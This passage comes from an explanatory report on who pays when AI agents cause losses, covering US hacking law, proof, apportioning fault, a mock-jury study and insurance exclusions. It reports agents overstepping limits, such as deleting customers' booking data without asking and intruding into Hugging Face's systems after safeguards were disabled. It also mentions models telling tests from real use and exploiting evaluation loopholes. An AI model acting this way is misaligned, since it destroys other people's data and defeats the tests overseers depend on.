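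The RISE Act would also reduce the legal risk of disclosing a failure. Under ordinary law, publishing a failure gives a developer's opponents evidence, but under the bill it would be the way to avoid lawsuits. The bill's duty to update would be stricter than what many US states now require after a sale.

#### The case against it

The RISE Act would abandon the principle that a warning does not excuse an avoidable defect. A developer that documented the record-merging failure could decline to add a cheap check and remain immune, as long as its choice was careless rather than reckless. The learned-intermediary rule for medicines is much narrower. It determines whom the drug company must warn, and a patient can still claim that the warning given to the doctor was inadequate. The US Supreme Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that a drug company could be liable for an inadequate warning even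 though the federal regulator had approved the label. The bill does not assign a regulator to review what developers publish.

Developers would also have to document only the failures they know about, so one that tested little would have little to disclose, although a court might eventually call that reckless. The two system cards also suggest that a busy doctor may not understand a long disclosure. Under a more modest bill, courts could presume that a developer's warnings were adequate if it disclosed fully, but patients could still argue that a safer design was available. This would reward developers for disclosing failures and still give them a reason to fix them.

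Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still with the Senate Commerce Committee. It was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. It would not have affected the PocketOS case, because programming a booking system requires no licence. State law would still govern claims over that deletion, and Anthropic's system card could help either side.

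## Whether the injured party can prove the case and be paid

Suppose a software company's AI agent deletes a car rental firm's reservations, and the firm loses $100,000 in bookings and staff time. The firm has a contract with the software company (the deployer) but none with the provider that sold the agent. The firm never accepted the provider's liability cap or received its warnings, so neither reduces the firm's rights. The firm may still recover very little, because it needs a legal claim that covers financial loss, proof of what the agent did and why, and a defendant with money or insurance.

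### Suing without a contract

The firm's simplest claim is against the deployer for breach of contract. That claim can cover lost revenue and often requires no proof of carelessness, although their contract may cap what the deployer owes.

The firm has to sue the provider in tort, where the rule on pure economic loss blocks most claims. California makes an exception for some defendants whose work was meant to affect the claimant in particular. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the state's supreme court let a restaurant sue a builder for profits lost during a slow renovation, although the restaurant's landlord had hired the builder. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), it refused to let local businesses recover income lost when a gas leak drove residents away. A provider that sells one agent to a million customers is more like the gas company, while an integrator that built a booking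 agent specially for rental firms would be closer to the builder.

### Hacking law and the need for intent

If the agent had broken into the rental firm's own computers, for instance to fetch a missing booking, the firm might have another claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, lets people sue for damage or loss caused by a violation, usually if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. They don't need a contract with the defendant, and they can recover economic loss.

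But the Act's offences of unauthorised access apply only to someone who gains access knowingly or intentionally. In most US criminal statutes, "knowingly" means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. An AI agent is not a legal person, and the people who set it to work may have wanted it only to make a booking. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, is concerned that an agent might do what would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

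Other lawyers think existing law could reach some of these cases. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a provision that covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and ran it on a system with a link to the outside world, as OpenAI did before its agents hacked Hugging Face. They rely on two precedents:

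- In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.
- In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge let a car owner's claim proceed against a manufacturer whose remote software update had allegedly caused unintended damage.

Both cases help an injured party when nobody intended the damage, but they help less when nobody intended the access either, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers and Porsche chose to send the update. The recklessness provision has the same limit, since it still requires intentional access even though recklessness is enough for the damage. The argument is therefore much stronger against a company that told a model to practise hacking than against one that asked an agent to tidy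 up its bookings. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) also separates cases by what people told the agent to do. A user who orders a break-in is treated like any other hacker. If the instructions were vague, much depends on whether the break-in was foreseeable. The doctrine of wilful blindness may apply, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Skipping a test would not be enough on its own. If neither the developer nor the operator could have expected the break-in, criminal intent is hard to prove, though earlier incidents or ignored warnings would make it easier.

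A civil case in California suggests a more practical route. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser shopped for people through their Amazon accounts. The customers had consented, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, focusing on the access that continued after Amazon's refusal rather than on whether a person had directed each visit. The order is on hold pending appeal. By the same reasoning, a rental firm that had told a deployer to keep its agent out would have better evidence of intent if the agent returned.

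Even then, the provider would have a strong defence, because the Act bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Britain has a similar gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that the Computer Misuse Act also requires intent to secure access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

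Weil's doubt therefore seems right about hacking law in ordinary business use. It would go too far if applied to all civil liability, since negligence does not require intent. But a firm that has lost only money would still face the rule on pure economic loss if it sued in negligence.

### Proving what the agent did and why

The rental firm first has to show that the agent, rather than an employee or an outside hacker, deleted its reservations. The host's log should record the command, the time and the credential used. To show who was careless, the firm also needs the deployer's instructions and the product's settings, and it holds none of these records.

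In a US lawsuit, the firm can demand records from its opponents and from companies outside the case, but it may have to sue before it knows whom to blame. Companies may delete their logs on a routine schedule before then. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records. But if electronic records are lost, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. A letter asking every company in the chain to keep its logs is therefore worth sending in the first few days.

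Alston & Bird advises companies to keep records of prompts, permissions, tool use and approvals, partly because they may show what the company intended and which risks it knew about. The same records could help prove that a company was careless, which may tempt some companies to keep fewer records.

Even a complete log doesn't show why the model produced the command. The best available evidence may be an experiment in which an expert runs the same model in the same situation many times. Suppose it deletes the data in 30 of 1,000 runs with the deployer's instructions, and in 28 of 1,000 with much clearer ones. Better instructions would have made little difference, which suggests the fault lies in the model or the product. If clearer instructions cut the number to 1 in 1,000, the deployer looks more at fault. The experiment requires the same model version, which the provider may have retired,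 and an expert whose fees could use up much of a $100,000 claim.

Courts have occasionally helped claimants who could not know which defendant harmed them. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's supreme court required the doctors and nurses who had looked after him to explain their conduct. A rental firm whose three suppliers blame one another is in a somewhat similar position, but courts have seldom extended the rule beyond medicine. The EU's Product Liability Directive has presumptions that make proof easier, but companies cannot claim under it.

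A legislature could also remove the need to prove fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes no-fault schemes that would quickly compensate people harmed by AI agents. The claimant would still have to show that an agent caused the loss, but not that the model's training or the deployer's instructions were faulty. Someone would have to fund the scheme, and companies would have less reason to be careful unless their contributions depended on their safety records.

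### When the deployer cannot pay

Suppose the rental firm proves its case and the court finds the provider 20% at fault and the deployer 80%, but the deployer is insolvent. How much the firm receives then depends on a rule that is not specific to AI and varies between US states.

Under proportionate liability, also called several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The provider pays $20,000, and the firm loses the other $80,000 because the other defendant has no money. Under joint and several liability, the firm can collect the whole $100,000 from either defendant. The provider therefore pays it all and has a claim for $80,000 against the other defendant.

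| Rule | Provider pays | Rental firm goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% at fault | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Missing share divided among the remaining parties at fault | $100,000 | $0 |

The last rule differs from joint liability when the claimant was also careless. If the firm were 5% at fault, the provider 20% and the insolvent deployer 75%, the court would divide the deployer's share between the firm and the provider in the ratio of one to four. The firm would then bear $20,000 and the provider $80,000. Under joint and several liability with a deduction for the firm's own fault, the provider would pay $95,000.

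Somebody has to bear the missing $80,000, and joint liability puts it on the provider rather than the rental firm, which was not at fault. The usual objection is that the provider then pays five times its share. Joint liability also gives claimants a reason to look for some small fault in whichever company is richest. The provider can offset its added risk by asking its customers to carry insurance, or by charging more to those that don't. These measures work better for a provider that sells directly to businesses than for one whose model reaches them through several other companies.

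### How mock jurors divided the blame

In the United States, a jury often decides these percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI itself, which cannot pay damages. They recruited 199 US participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault: whether a careful person would have acted differently, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable.

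Nguyen and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that develops and offers the AI system, and "user" for whoever sets it to work. In the terms used so far, these are the provider and the deployer, respectively.

Each participant judged two of four scenarios, all involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a scammer faked an influencer's kidnapping with a fan's cloned recordings of her voice. In another, a man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI diet plan and the friend's own advice to fast. In a third, an AI system reproduced passages of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded.

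The data-loss scenario is close to the cases discussed here. The owner of an online electronics shop manages a server shared with a neighbour who runs a restaurant, but ignores two emails recommending free backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The AI finds the server full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most belong to the shop. The shop owner is the victim, the restaurant owner the deployer, and the AI company the provider.

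The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the provider, the deployer and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned the rules that turn fault into money, and divided it once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive. A third of them, chosen at random, learned only rules under which payments change gradually. The others learned one rule with a threshold, such as the rule that a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing.

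In the first phase, 190 participants passed the attention checks in both scenarios, and 69 of them (36%) put some blame on the AI in at least one scenario. Participants put some blame on the AI in 37% of the answers about the lost data and about 10% of those about the diet plan.

The second phase produced 97 answers in which participants had to reassign the AI's share of the blame. Suppose a juror had blamed the victim 10%, the provider 40%, the deployer 35% and the AI 15%. If the provider should absorb the AI's whole share, the new figures for the victim, provider and deployer should be 10%, 55% and 35%. If all three shares should grow in proportion, they should be about 12%, 47% and 41%. One participant who began with these figures ended with 25%, 30% and 45%, which put more blame on both the victim and the deployer than either method would.

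| Who received blame beyond the benchmark | If the provider should absorb the AI's share | If all shares should grow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 answers | 10 answers |
| Deployer only | 31 answers | 13 answers |
| Both | 17 answers | 3 answers |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". The 73% depends on attributing the AI's fault to the provider. A juror who holds the deployer view, that a business should answer for the agent it uses, would dispute that and deliberately shift the blame to the restaurant owner. Shifting blame to the victim is harder to defend, because it reduces his compensation for something the AI did. By the stricter proportional measure, blame shifted to the victim in 13 of 95 answers.

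Learning the rules changed little in the third phase. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that the participant had just learned about, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned of any threshold. Participants whose answers crossed tended to give new reasons and did not mention the money. In the data-loss scenario, one participant lowered the shop owner's share of fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the owner's compensation, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation.

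Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Under that rule, the victim would not lose money when blame shifted from the provider to a penniless deployer, as long as the provider was still partly at fault. They acknowledge that the rule would not help when blame shifts to the victim.

An online mock jury cannot show what a real one would do. The participants all had university degrees, read a paragraph instead of hearing witnesses, and decided alone. Real jurors deliberate together after hearing lawyers argue about whom to blame. A real verdict form would not normally list the AI as an option. No group in the experiment started with only the three legal persons, so it cannot show whether jurors who were never invited to blame the AI would treat victims differently. Each scenario also had a single AI company,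 so the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between a model's developer and an integrator. The shop owner's loss consisted of lost profits and the cost of rebuilding data, and a judge might dismiss such a claim as pure economic loss before any jury heard it.

### What insurers now exclude

If an insolvent deployer has liability insurance, the rental firm can often collect from the insurer. In Britain, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 provides for this. But the firm generally gets no more than the policy covers, so an exclusion the deployer accepted can defeat the firm's claim even if the firm has never seen the policy.

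Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers call losses that fall under such policies "silent AI", and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that the period of silent AI is ending. In January 2026 Verisk, which publishes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional AI exclusions, and its description of them appears in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

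| Form | What it removes, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work |

The first form defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent acts by producing text, so the definition probably covers it. Lyons expects disputes over the words "arising out of". If an agent records the wrong dose and a nurse gives it without checking, the insurer will say the injury arose out of AI, and the hospital will say it arose out of the nurse's mistake. Many US courts read the phrase broadly, but they tend to read exclusions narrowly.

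These forms matter a great deal to an injured patient but hardly affect the rental firm, because standard general liability policies already exclude most losses from deleting electronic data, which they don't treat as tangible property. The firm would need the deployer to have a cyber policy or errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. The more important exclusion for the firm is therefore one that the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced in 2025 for errors-and-omissions and some other policies. The industry calls it "absolute" because it removes cover for the use or development of AI in such general terms.

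It is not yet clear how many policies contain these exclusions. A lawyer who represents policyholders told Insurance Journal that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use Verisk's forms, but a Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording still did not address AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

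Insurers reasonably worry about many losses occurring at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $500,000. It should expect about ten losses a year, totaling $5 million. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely see more than 20. But if the companies all use the same AI model and a bad update causes a loss at one in ten of them, the insurer owes $50 million at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of business deployments of such models.

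### New AI cover and its conditions

Some insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, and Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's market, covers false outputs and wider AI liability. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The comparison relies largely on insurers' public statements and counts a threat as covered if the marketing names it, so it probably overstates what these policies would pay.

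The new cover usually comes with conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance to an audit. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If PocketOS had been insured on such terms, the monitoring might have helped the rental firms more than the policy.

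Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude risks they cannot yet bear, such as losses from failures of upstream model providers. That would protect insurers from a provider's bad update, but a deployer such as the rental firm could then buy AI insurance, find that it didn't cover a fault in the model, and still have to claim against the provider.

### How insurance can set testing standards

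An insurer has a reason to check how its customers work. In the earlier example, narrower credentials cost a deployer $1,000 a year and cut its expected loss from $5,000 to $1,000. An insurer could lower the premium by up to $4,000 in response, so the deployer would save money by being careful. An insurer could also refuse to cover an agent that nobody had tested. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that insurers would in effect become private regulators.

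Insurers' response to electricity is a good precedent. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with its new dangers. For AI agents, they propose that insurers require regular performance tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, and use the scores to set premiums. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells such insurance. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) suggests pricing the risk from records of what agents actually did, which would give deployers a reason to keep the logs that an injured party later needs.

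Insurers do not always set standards for managing AI risk. An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has no reason to inspect it, and one competing for customers may ask few questions. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

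The insurer may also require the wrong precautions. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Even well-chosen tests can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A provider may also update a model several times during a one-year policy, whereas an electrical appliance stays the same after it passes its test.

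Policy conditions can also leave the injured party with nothing. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. The customer agreed to the cancellation. If a deployer falsely told its insurer that it tested every agent, the insurer might cancel the policy for the same reason. The rental firm would then lose its best source of payment because of the same carelessness that harmed it.

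### What each view would change for the claimant

The three views of responsibility remove different obstacles for the rental firm.

| Obstacle | Deployer answers | Provider answers | Responsibility divided by fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract with the provider | Does not matter, since the firm sues the company it dealt with | Removed if the law gives outsiders a claim | Removed if the law gives outsiders a claim against each company |
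| Pure economic loss | Removed for the deployer's own customers, who can sue in contract | Removed only if the law covers financial loss and lets companies sue | Remains unless the law says otherwise |
| Proof of what happened and why | Easiest if the firm need only show that the agent caused the loss | Firm must usually still prove a defect | Hardest, since the court compares every company's conduct |
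| Insolvent deployer | Remains | Removed if the provider can pay | Removed only with joint liability and a solvent company at fault |
| Insurance exclusions | Matter most, because the deployer may be small | Matter less if the provider is large | Matter for each company that cannot pay its share |

Under the deployer view, the firm has the simplest case, but the deployer may be unable to pay the judgment. Under the provider view, the defendant is richer, but the AI LEAD Act is still only a bill, and companies might not be able to sue under it even if Congress passed it. If responsibility is divided by fault, the firm can pursue more companies but has to prove more against each one.

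Drivers generally have to carry insurance, so that a careless driver's victims can be paid even if the driver cannot pay. A similar duty for businesses that connect agents to other people's records would protect the rental firm under any of the three views. The law would also have to limit what insurers could exclude, because otherwise a deployer could comply by buying a policy that did not cover AI.
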